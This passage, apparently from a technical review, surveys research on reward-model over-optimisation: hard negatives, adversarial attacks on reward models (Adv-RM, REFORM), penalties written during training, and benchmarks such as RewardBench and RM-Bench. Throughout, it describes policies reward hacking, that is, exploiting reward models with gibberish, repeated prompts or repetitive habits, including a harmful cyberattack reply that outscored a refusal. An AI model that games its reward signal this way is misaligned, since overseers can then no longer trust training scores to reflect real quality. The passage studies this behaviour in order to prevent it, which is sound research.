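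In another experiment, Liu and colleagues deliberately biased the training data by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the preferred responses. They trained both kinds of reward model on this data, then added the phrase to some of the candidates in best-of-N. The ordinary reward model picked responses with the phrase more often than the one trained on off-topic pairs. In the off-topic pairs, responses with the phrase also appear under the wrong prompts, where they lose or tie, so the phrase stops predicting a win. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* later compared its own method with Liu and colleagues' method.

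### Pairs that differ in one quality

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that constructs examples much closer to near misses. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as accuracy or relevance, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. For the question about boiling water, it might change 90 °C to 75 °C in the good answer. The original then becomes the preferred response and the altered copy the rejected one.

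A rewrite often changes other features too. A clearer answer may also be longer, and the reward model could then learn to favour length. To counter this, Srivastava and colleagues pair the same two answers with an unrelated question and label them as a tie. For a margin m, the loss on a tie is

loss = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when m is 0, and rises to 1.13 when m is 2 or −2. Two irrelevant answers should therefore get equal scores, however much they differ in length or style. As in RRM, a filter keeps only pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence.

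Srivastava and colleagues trained three language models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, as both Bradley–Terry reward models and models that compare two responses directly. Their table gives these RewardBench accuracies for the Bradley–Terry model based on Gemma-2-9B:

| Training data | Average | Difficult chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% |
| With off-topic pairs (RRM) | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% |
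| Crome | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% |

Crome had the highest average for every model, but it beat RRM on difficult chat in only three of the six settings. Near misses therefore had no consistent advantage over off-topic negatives on the comparisons where one would most expect it.

Srivastava and colleagues also trained a version with the single-quality pairs but no ties, and every version with ties did better. They tested robustness by rewording responses or adding irrelevant text without changing the meaning. The best version on that test tied a preferred answer with a rejected one that had been rewritten to match its substance but keep the rejected answer's style. Training a reward model to ignore irrelevant differences may be as important as training it to notice small differences that matter.

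They also used the reward models for best-of-N on the 2,985 RewardBench prompts, with GPT-4 as judge. The last column leaves out ties.

| N | Crome's choice wins | Ordinary model's choice wins | Ties | Crome's share of decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

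Crome's win rate rises with N because there are fewer ties, while its share of the decided comparisons stays at two thirds. If the ordinary model were already starting to over-optimise, that share should rise. However, the test covers a short range, since best-of-32 is only about 2.5 nats of KL divergence, and comparing the two models directly can't show whether either model's choices get better or worse as N grows.

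Crome also did well on tests with a more objective measure. It led on GSM8K, a set of maths problems with known answers, at every value of N tested. On WildGuardTest, which contains harmful requests, the responses it selected complied less often than those the other models selected, and the difference grew with N. The two groups of responses refused harmless requests about equally often.

### Telling excellent responses from very good ones

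Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate how much errors among the highest-scoring responses matter as optimisation continues. They assume that gold rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy gives out the same range of scores but may put the responses in a different order. If g(u) is the gold reward of a response with proxy score u, the exact KL-penalised policy has

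average gold reward = ∫ g(u) exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Because the scores have the same distribution whatever their order, the KL divergence depends only on β. The average gold reward is also the policy's win rate against the starting policy.

The table shows the formula's results for a perfect proxy and three faulty ones. In the last column, the worst 1% of responses get the highest scores and the rest keep their order.

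| KL (nats) | Perfect proxy | Top 10% in reverse order | Bottom 90% in reverse order | Worst 1% at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 2.4 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

A proxy that ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly is poor at first but nearly perfect at 3.6 nats. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ranking the best responses correctly is enough to guide training. This holds only if poor responses don't receive top scores. In this example, misranking near misses among the best responses lowers performance by at most 0.1, while overrating exploit responses, the worst 1%, lowers it by more than 0.6.

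The experiments use rubrics in place of an ordinary reward model. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 writes a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, and a smaller model checks which ones a response meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 compares two responses and adds or changes criteria to tell the two apart.

In one medical example, two responses gave the correct diagnosis and both scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then made changes that included a new criterion on urgent imaging, which only one response had mentioned. The scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

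Zhang and colleagues compared refinement on "good" pairs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with refinement on "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also refined rubrics four times, each time on the two top-scoring responses, using either Gemini 2.5 Pro or a mixture of 16 models. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. These are the results on medical questions, where GPT-4.1 judged the win rates and HealthBench is a benchmark based on criteria that experts curated:

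| Rubric | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Comparing one good pair with one great pair is the fairest test, because the number of refinements is the same. The great pair does better on both measures.

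In longer training runs, the win rate and benchmark score peaked early and then fell quickly with the initial rubrics and with those refined on a single pair. With rubrics refined repeatedly on varied responses, both measures stayed high for much longer but still declined late in training. By the tests set out earlier, repeated refinement delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. Since refining on a single great pair didn't produce the delay, the number and variety of comparisons may have mattered more than the closeness of the responses compared.

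GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win-rate comparisons, so the rubrics and judgments could contain the same mistakes. The HealthBench results showed the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the judge's bias alone explains the result.

Zhang and colleagues also trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models, using GPT-4.1's preferences between pairs of medical responses. Training on pairs from the starting policy gave a win rate of 26.8% and a HealthBench score of 0.304. Pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results, at 22.4% and 0.280. Training on both sets, which doubled the data, raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score almost unchanged at 0.303.

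They suggest that the reward model learned superficial features from the strong responses, ones that a language-model judge tends to favour. A rubric has to state a difference as a criterion about content, whereas a reward model can use any feature that separates the two texts. Near misses among excellent responses therefore helped in rubrics but not in this ordinary reward model, at least with about 5,000 such pairs.

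### How a few constructed pairs can teach a bias

Even a small number of constructed pairs can do harm. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that people and GPT-4 tend to prefer responses with bold text and lists, and that GPT-4's preference is usually stronger. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) follows the same research group's procedure for planting such a preference. It starts with 71,600 ordinary pairs and adds pairs that show the same response with and without formatting, always labelling the formatted version as better.

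Bold pairs made up only 0.7% of the training data and list pairs 1.4%, yet ordinary training still produced a format bias. Filtering out the biased examples only partly reduced the bias and also lowered accuracy on RewardBench. Two debiasing methods brought the formatted version's win rate close to 50%.

Such a small number of pairs can have this effect because everything except the formatting cancels out of the margin. In near misses made by small edits, everything except the edit cancels out, which is useful when the edit changes the quality and harmful when it mainly changes the style. If a developer added 10,000 constructed near misses to these 71,600 pairs and the edit mainly changed the style in 5% of them, those 500 pairs would be 0.6% of the data, nearly the same share as the bold pairs.

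The table compares the experiments. Only the rubric experiment followed a policy far enough to see its quality decline.

| Method | Kind of negative | Policy optimised against the reward model? | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Preference Sampling | Rejected responses that another reward model scores highly | No, it trains the policy directly | Margin, independent reward score, judge's preference | Margin 0.349 to 2.723, score 0.431 to 0.430, 59% wins and 14% losses |
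| Adaptive margin | Strongest preferences, so mostly easy | No | Training and validation loss | Minor improvement from the margin alone |
| RRM | Off-topic responses that a reward model misjudged | Best-of-64 and DPO | Length-adjusted win rate | 40.5% to 62.8% (best-of-64), 33.5% to 52.5% (DPO) |
| Crome | Answers made worse in one quality, plus ties | Best-of-32 | GPT-4's preference | 45% wins and 22% losses, with a steady share of decided comparisons |
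| Refined rubrics | Pairs of strong responses | GRPO | Win rate and HealthBench during training | Higher scores and a later decline |
| Bradley–Terry model with added strong pairs | Pairs of strong responses | GRPO | Win rate and HealthBench | Win rate 26.8% to 30.7%, HealthBench unchanged |
| Planted format pairs | The same response without formatting | No | Preference for formatted text | A bias from 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs |

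## Experiments that train on responses which fooled the reward model

Several experiments have found that adding responses that fooled a reward model to its training data, labelled as rejected, makes the model harder to exploit. Their results differ on whether the benefit lasts once a new policy trains against the updated model.

### Training a policy to attack the reward model

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* introduces Adv-RM, a method that trains a separate policy to produce responses that exploit a target reward model. Nobody reads these responses, so the method uses low scores from a second reward model as an automatic sign that a response is poor. The aim is to produce responses that the target model scores above average and the second model scores very low.

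Both models' scores are on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacking policy's reward is

target score − λ × second score, if the target score is above a threshold

target score − a large constant, otherwise

The threshold is the average score the target model gives to the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so a low score from the second model counts for much more than a high score from the target. With λ = 10, a response earns 30.5 if the target scores it at 0.5 and the second model at −3, but −7 if the target scores it at 3 and the second model at 1. Ordinary training against the target would favour the response scored at 3, so the attack may collect different responses from those an ordinary policy would reach.

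A filter then keeps a response only if its target score is above the threshold and its "target score − λ × second score" is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy. Each surviving response becomes the rejected response in a new pair, and the preferred response is one from the starting policy with an above-average target score. The researchers added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, with no human labelling, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the procedure. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

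The method relies on reward models disagreeing more about poor responses. The researchers tested this with a gold model and two reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05 among the starting policy's responses and −0.70 among adversarial responses. Disagreement is therefore nearly useless for ranking ordinary responses, but large disagreement is a fairly good sign of a bad response. Some of the difference between the two correlations may arise because disagreement varies more among adversarial responses, since correlations tend to be weaker over a narrow range.

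The attack also misses responses that both reward models overrate, a limitation the paper acknowledges, because it finds only responses on which the models disagree. Two models trained on the same comparisons will probably share any bias in those comparisons, such as a preference for long answers.

### What the attack found

The researchers attacked three reward models that ranked among the best on RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversarial response above an ordinary one but the judge preferred the ordinary one. Four people, who didn't know which method produced each response, judged 50 samples for each method. The last column of the table gives the success rate for a policy trained for three times the best number of steps.

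| Reward model attacked | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Over-trained policy, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The attack exposed a different weakness in each model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the larger Nemotron model overrated text without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others.

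Llama 405B detected only 24% of the failures for the smaller Nemotron model, while people detected 83%. A language-model judge can therefore miss most of the faults that people see, and experiments that rely on one may understate how much a policy has worsened.

The over-trained policies rarely produced anything so bad. Many of their responses were good apart from quirks such as too much formatting. In the test with a gold model, a stricter criterion counted only responses whose gold score was at least 1.96 standard deviations below the starting policy's average. Adv-RM's responses met this criterion on every test prompt, while the over-trained policy's responses met it on 1.3% of them. Adv-RM is good at finding terrible responses that a reward model scores highly, but training the reward model to give gibberish low scores may not correct the milder faults that ordinary training exploits.

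### Longer runs, little higher quality

The researchers next trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the repaired reward models. In the gold-model test, the best gold reward rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that the reward declined less afterwards. With human preference data, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model.

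Extra data alone is unlikely to explain this. RRM, the comparison method with off-topic negatives, received two to five times the original amount of data and also did well, but its training was less stable than training with about 1,000 adversarial pairs. Adding more adversarial pairs made the final policy worse. The researchers suspect that the pairs are too similar to one another, so the reward model overfits to them.

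Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, going from 83.3% to 84.0%, but two rounds of Adv-RM tripled the GPU time from 224 hours to 672. An ordinary run took 32 hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM added 192 hours for the attacking policy and 32 for the new reward model.

A delay of this kind is what one would expect if retraining removed the commonest exploit and left a rarer one. In the earlier example with four responses, 0.3% of the starting policy's output was an exploit response with a gold reward of −2 and a proxy reward of 4. Suppose there is also a second exploit response, ten times rarer, with a gold reward of −2 and a proxy reward of 3. Retraining corrects the first one's score but not the second's. Best-of-N then gives these average gold rewards:

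| N | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.95 |
| 64 | 1.24 | 1.92 |
| 256 | −0.28 | 1.70 |
| 1,000 | −1.85 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | −2.00 | −1.80 |

After retraining, the collapse still happens, but at about eleven times as many samples, or 2.4 nats later. Someone who stopped at 64 samples would miss it and conclude that retraining had solved the problem.

### Whether robustness carries over to other attacks

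The failure of Adv-RM's attack after two rounds shows only that the reward model resists that attack. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested how well training against one attack protects against others. Three of their attacks edit a rejected response step by step until it outscores the preferred one. The first makes simple changes such as typing errors and repeated words, the second uses the reward model's gradients to guide word swaps, and the third makes plausible word swaps proposed by another language model. A fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the preferred response and succeeds if the score goes up.

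The defence adds a penalty to the reward model's training loss whenever an altered text scores above its original. The combined method in the table covers three kinds of alteration and also trains the model on small changes to its internal representation of words. The table gives success rates, with the average number of editing steps in brackets.

| Reward model trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence |
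|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% (98) | 95% (94) | 99% (49) | 2.3% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 74% (226) | 68% (258) | 97% (76) | 2.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 85% (163) | 92% (142) | 98% (74) | 0.03% |
| The combined method | 63% (276) | 65% (272) | 97% (83) | 0.03% |

Training against gradient-guided swaps made that attack much harder but barely reduced the success of plausible swaps. Training against inserted sentences nearly eliminated that attack and gave modest protection against the rest. Every defence could still be beaten, but the attacks had a generous budget of 512 steps with 256 candidate texts each, so a defence could slow an attack without lowering its success rate much. Plausible swaps needed 83 steps on average against the combined method, up from 49.

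Tamber and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against an ordinary reward model and against hardened ones. With a weak KL penalty, a language-model judge preferred the policy trained against the moderately hardened model in 46% of comparisons and the policy trained against the ordinary model in 43%. With a penalty twice as strong, the figures were 46% and 40%. These gains are small but statistically significant. The policies trained against hardened models also drifted less from their starting point. The judge compared only finished policies, so the results don't show whether quality was still rising or had already peaked.

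### Searching for good responses with low scores

Adv-RM can't find good responses that the reward model underrates, which cause Type II reward hacking. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses a method called REFORM to search for both these and overrated bad responses.

REFORM steers a language model as it generates text. To find good responses that the reward model scores too low, it starts with a policy that follows human preferences. At each step it takes the policy's most probable next tokens and picks one that lowers the reward model's score, with an extra term meant to keep the text fluent. To find bad responses that the reward model scores too high, it starts with a policy trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the score. The starting policy determines whether a response is labelled good or bad, so no human needs to judge it.

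In one example, the reward model gave −1.2 to a refusal to help with a cyberattack and 2.1 to a fluent reply that did help. The refusal was full of stray capitals and misspellings. In another example, a badly misspelt reply about stealing personal data scored 6.0, well above both replies in the original pair.

Pathmanathan and Huang build these variants only for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, citing evidence that such pairs strongly influence reward learning. The reward model separates these pairs most widely, so REFORM turns the easiest comparisons into hard ones. It keeps a variant only if the reward model now ranks the pair incorrectly.

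They tested the retrained models by making test responses wordier, or by repeating, misspelling or capitalising harmful words. On average, these changes reduced the retrained models' accuracy less than the original model's, although robustness to capitals got slightly worse. Accuracy on unchanged pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each test used 512 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so these drops could be due to chance.

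The policies trained or selected with REFORM were about as good as before and slightly less harmful. But the tests used best-of-16, which is under 2 nats, and PPO with early stopping, so they don't show what would have happened later in training. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim universal robustness, and they note that generating every possible failure may be intractable.

### Retraining round after round

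A developer can also use the trained policy to attack the reward model, as Wolf and colleagues did in their four rounds of retraining. Average scores made the improvement from round to round look more complete than it was, so the comparison of proxy and gold reward distributions, on the same scale, is more informative. The distributions were close where the policy's responses resembled the reward model's training data. In every round they moved apart again at high KL divergence, most quickly in the first. A proxy can therefore match the gold model on average and still score some responses from a heavily optimised policy wrongly.

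Retraining reaches a stable point if the reward model doesn't change when it is retrained on the responses of the policy it produced. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees steady progress towards such a point under three conditions. The first two concern the shape of the reward model's loss. The third is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning generally violates this third condition.

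Suppose two exploit responses are equally common at the start and score 1.0 and 0.9. With β at 0.05, the exact KL-penalised policy produces the first 7.4 times as often as the second. If retraining lowers the first response's score to 0.8, the ratio reverses. A reward model then trained only on the latest responses would see few examples of the first exploit and might start to overrate it again. This could be one reason why training on comparisons from all rounds worked better than training on only the newest, though the larger amount of data is another.

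Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds instead of their data. This worked no better than using the latest model alone when the proxies had 70 million parameters. With proxies of 160 million parameters, some combinations performed almost as well by the fourth round as training on all the data.

### Retraining on exploits from a full training run

The counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues is the most direct test of whether repaired reward models stay repaired. The original reward model learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. The policy, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained for 200 steps and wrote 16 replies to each of 32 conversations at every step. The researchers measured quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which the policy talks to 50 simulated patients for ten turns each and a language model rates the conversations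 from 1 to 6. When the policy trained with the original reward model, its MindEval score rose and then fell.

During a separate run, another language model had listed 20 behaviours that the reward model seemed to reward, such as asking several questions at once or explaining the science behind a simple exercise. Baldo and colleagues used replies from training to build about 15,000 new pairs. In each pair, the rejected reply showed at least one of the listed behaviours, while the preferred reply showed none and scored above the 75th percentile under the original reward model. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 or so. Test accuracy was 78.48% for the original model and 78.61% for the new one.

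A new policy trained against this model went through the same rise and fall. Baldo and colleagues' two lists of exploited behaviours overlap considerably, although they describe the second set as mostly different from the first. Of the 15 entries in the second list, one, on stacked questions, has the same title as an entry in the first. At least five more describe nearly the same thing as an earlier entry, including long restatements of what the patient said and questions that offer possible answers to choose from. The new pairs had targeted these behaviours directly, so retraining didn't fully remove even the exploits it was meant to correct.

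Some of the new behaviours may be a side effect of the retraining. Most entries in the first list involve saying too much, but two in the second involve saying too little, such as ending a conversation with the single word "Night." In about a third of the retrained model's data, the rejected response usually had a wordy habit, so the model may have learned to favour brevity in general. Constructed pairs had similarly led reward models to favour bold text and lists.

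The choice of pairs may also have weakened the repair. A rejected reply only had to show a listed behaviour, so the original reward model might already have scored it below the preferred one. If the percentile refers to replies to the same conversation, and the listed behaviours have no effect on scores, the original model would rank about seven in eight of the new pairs correctly. The true share is probably lower, because the behaviours were listed for earning high scores, but many of the 15,000 pairs may still have been easy for the model. The preferred replies were also picked using the original model's scores, so they could contain exploits missing from the list.

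The unchanged accuracy doesn't show whether the new model had learned to reject the listed behaviours, since accuracy on a test set of mostly ordinary comparisons would barely change if it had.

### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues conclude that developers should correct exploitation while the policy is training. Their method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model as it is and subtracts penalties from its score:

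training reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of active penalties that the response triggers

Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores. It looks for flaws that are common among the higher-scoring responses and describes each one precisely enough to check in a single response. To become a penalty, a flaw must appear in responses to at least two prompts, and a second check discards it if an existing penalty covers the same behaviour. At most one new penalty takes effect each time. A smaller language model then checks every response against the full list of penalties. A penalty is removed from the list if no sampled response triggers it.

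Suppose one reply scores 1.4 and triggers two penalties, while another scores 0.9 and triggers none. Training on the reward model's score alone would favour the first reply. The penalties lower its reward to 0.4, so training favours the second.

| Task | Training reward | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 | Reward model's score, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
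| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Penalties raised the peak score and reduced the later decline, whereas Adv-RM barely raised the peak. The scores still fell slightly by the end. Part of that fall may be noise, since chance tends to inflate the highest score among many checkpoints.

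The same language model, GLM 5.2, proposed the penalties and rated the conversations, so its ratings could have rewarded the removal of habits that GLM 5.2 in particular rates low. Baldo and colleagues checked this by having two other language models rate the same counselling conversations. Both gave the policy trained with penalties a final score of 4.06, while the policy trained without penalties scored 3.54 from one and 3.36 from the other.

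About half of the gain in counselling came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers using natural language and avoiding repeated phrases. Late in training, the policy trained with penalties averaged 3.66 on this criterion, compared with 2.52 for the policy trained without them. The gap on clinical accuracy was only 0.19. Much of the decline in quality that the benchmark measured was therefore repetition.

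Repetition is difficult to correct with preference pairs. A reply that begins with "Okay" is no worse than one that doesn't, so a person comparing the two would have no reason to reject it. The problem appears only when 60% of replies begin that way. Without penalties, over 90% of counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 listed behaviours by the end of training, and replies averaged more than four. With penalties, the average was below two. The habits also spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. In creative writing, the share of reasoning texts that named the online forum where the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

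Baldo and colleagues tried giving the reward model more of the conversation. The policy wrote up to four replies in a row to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones as context, so it could penalise repeated openings. The benchmark score still rose and then fell, and the policy showed some of the same behaviours as before.

Dynalize can act only on behaviour that is already visible. For example, replies beginning with "Okay" became more common under Dynalize too, until a penalty that covered them took effect. Dynalize also needs a language model to check every response. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that uses the reward model's internal activity. One policy searches a fixed reward model for exploits while the detector learns to recognise them.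 During normal training, responses that the detector flags as likely exploits earn less reward.

### Do the results conflict?

Adv-RM's attack stopped working after two rounds of retraining, but the counselling policy went on to exploit its retrained reward model. The experiments differ in many ways, so both results could be right.

| | Adv-RM | Baldo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of rejected responses | A policy trained to make two reward models disagree | Replies written during policy training |
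| Condition for rejecting a response | Above-average target score and large disagreement | At least one listed behaviour |
| Pairs added | About 1,000 per round, for two rounds | About 15,000, once |
| Task | General instructions | Clinical counselling |
| Policy | 8 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
| Length of training | Ordinary run best at about step 80, over-trained run of 240 steps | 200 steps |
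| Measure of quality | Two language models and a reward model, on single responses | Language models rating ten-turn conversations |

The kind of negative matters most. Every response that Adv-RM added had an above-average score from the reward model under attack, and most were bad enough for people to reject. Baldo's rejected replies were often acceptable on their own, and the original reward model may have ranked many of them correctly. Adv-RM's pairs were therefore better suited to correcting the reward model. But its attack would probably have missed the counselling habits, because two reward models trained on the same psychologists' preferences might both overrate long, reflective replies, and the attack would then find no disagreement between them.

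The way quality was measured also favours Adv-RM. A judge who sees one response at a time can't notice that most responses begin with the same word, whereas MindEval has a criterion for repetition. "Two to three times as many steps" refers to how long the policy stayed better than its starting point, and a policy can decline from its peak for some time before it falls below that level. Baldo and colleagues counted any sustained fall from the peak as exploitation.

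The step counts are not comparable, because the experiments used different learning rates and numbers of responses per step, and neither paper reports the KL divergence at which quality peaked. Baldo and colleagues also don't report how much later, if at all, the peak came with the retrained model. Their result shows that retraining did not prevent over-optimisation of that reward model, but it may have delayed it.

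Together, the experiments suggest that training on these responses delays over-optimisation rather than preventing it. Adv-RM allowed training to run longer but did not show that quality would never decline. Wolf and colleagues still found some over-optimisation after four rounds, even though a gold model had labelled every comparison correctly. Tamber and colleagues slowed attacks but rarely made them impossible. The retrained counselling model is the only case where exploitation clearly resumed in a full training run with a real preference model, but its negatives were the least carefully selected.

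One experiment could decide between the explanations. It would start from a single set of human comparisons and train four reward models, each with the same number of added pairs:

- ordinary comparisons
- near misses
- responses from an Adv-RM attack
- responses from a previous policy run that outscored a better response to the same prompt

People would label all the added pairs so that label quality didn't differ between the four sets. The researchers would then train the same policy against each reward model, with several random seeds, to at least three times the KL divergence at which quality peaks with the ordinary comparisons. At regular intervals, people who didn't know which reward model was used would rate single responses and whole conversations. The researchers would also track how often each known exploit appeared and search for new ones.

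If quality stayed level to the end with the fourth reward model, Baldo's retraining probably failed because of how they chose the pairs. If quality peaked later and then fell with both kinds of exploit response, retraining delays the decline, and the distance between the peaks would show how much more optimisation each set of pairs allows before quality falls. If only the ratings of whole conversations fell, the two papers would disagree mainly because they measured quality differently. Repeating the last two conditions for several rounds would show whether each round of retraining helps as much as the one before.

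## Whether accuracy on hard comparisons predicts resistance to exploitation

Benchmarks are a cheaper way to evaluate reward models than training a policy against each candidate and rating the results. They contain responses whose correct order is already known, and a reward model's score is the share of comparisons it ranks correctly. If accuracy on near misses predicted resistance to exploitation, developers could choose a reward model without training any policy. So far, benchmark accuracy has predicted the results of best-of-N sampling well, but those of reinforcement learning much less reliably.

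### Why easy pairs flatter a reward model

Each item in *RewardBench* (2024) has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, so random guessing scores 50%. An item is easy if the two responses differ in some obvious way that correlates with quality, because a reward model can then pick the chosen response by detecting that difference alone.

In RewardBench's maths items, for example, people wrote the correct solutions, and a version of GPT-4 without preference training wrote the incorrect ones. The human solutions skip steps and average 219 tokens, while the machine-written ones average 407. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, had GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions step by step and tested 14 reward models on both versions. The last column of the table shows how many of 500 maths problems a 7-billion-parameter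 policy got right when the reward model picked from 64 attempts.

| Reward model | Accuracy, human solutions | Accuracy, rewritten solutions | Problems right with best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant 1.4B | 95.1% | 20.2% | 26.2% |
| InternLM2 7B | 94.9% | 79.3% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | 66.4% | 65.2% | 52.8% |
| ReasonEval 7B | 14.8% | 38.8% | 37.0% |

The OpenAssistant model had an excellent score on the original pairs but was the worst of the 14 models at picking correct answers. Kim and colleagues suspect it relied on length. The Qwen model had a mediocre score on the original pairs but was the second best at picking correct answers.

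### How benchmarks build near misses

To remove such shortcuts, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) takes most of its correct and incorrect responses from the same model, GPT-4o. For factual questions, GPT-4o inserted errors into good answers, and people checked the results. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer wrong, but one reward model scored the two versions 4.48 and 4.47. It gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

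RM-Bench has every response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Three correct and three incorrect versions give nine comparisons per prompt. In the "normal" comparisons both responses have the same style. In the "easy" ones the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in the "hard" ones the incorrect response does. These are some of the 2024 results:

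| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron 340B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average score of nearly 40 models, yet it did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons and scored only 28.4% on the hard maths ones. SOLAR's results show why the hard and easy scores should be considered together. A reward model that favours short, plain answers will get many hard comparisons right and many easy ones wrong. A policy could also exploit that bias by giving too little information.

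*Aligning Agents via Planning* introduces Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark for judging AI agents that contains 1,171 pairs of attempts at tasks involving tools. About 70% of the attempts come from ordinary runs by various models, and the rest contain deliberate faults. To make near misses, the researchers edited the agent's own text in top-scoring attempts but kept the recorded tool calls and outputs. Each edit introduces one fault, such as following a constraint that the user has since changed. Three language-model judges scored every attempt from 1 to 5, and a pair counts as hard if the median scores differ by one point.

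The best evaluator, a general language model that compared the two attempts directly, averaged 70.0% accuracy, and the best reward model averaged 69.2%. Some of the errors may be exploitable. Evaluators often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls, so a policy trained against them could learn to call irrelevant tools. However, the main experiments measure only ranking accuracy, so they don't show whether a policy would do this.

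The researchers discarded pairs that stayed ambiguous after a second review, and kept the others only if a separate judge confirmed which response was better. Benchmark labels must be reliable, so the hard pairs are difficult for reward models but fairly clear to a careful judge. The two responses are more often close in wording or style than in quality. High accuracy on such pairs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on pairs so close in quality that people would split 55 to 45.

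*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by adding rejected responses. In most of its 1,865 items, a reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing gets 25% of them right. A reward model that ranked each pair correctly 90% of the time would get 73% of these items right if the three results were independent. Reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, but part of that drop comes from the four-way format rather than from closer pairs.

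RewardBench 2 also tests how reward models score equally good answers. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, so there are seven correct answers. A reward model should score all seven above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. A policy trained with a reward model that arbitrarily favoured "red" would learn to say "red" every time.

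In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on inputs reworded without changing their meaning. They suspected that some recent progress on standard benchmarks came from overfitting, in which case rewording should lower accuracy. They also developed more robust reward models. When used in alignment, these led to outputs that won up to 59% of comparisons with outputs obtained using an ordinary reward model. This is some evidence that robustness to rewording helps the policy, though not that it prevents a decline under further optimisation.

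### From benchmark scores to trained policies

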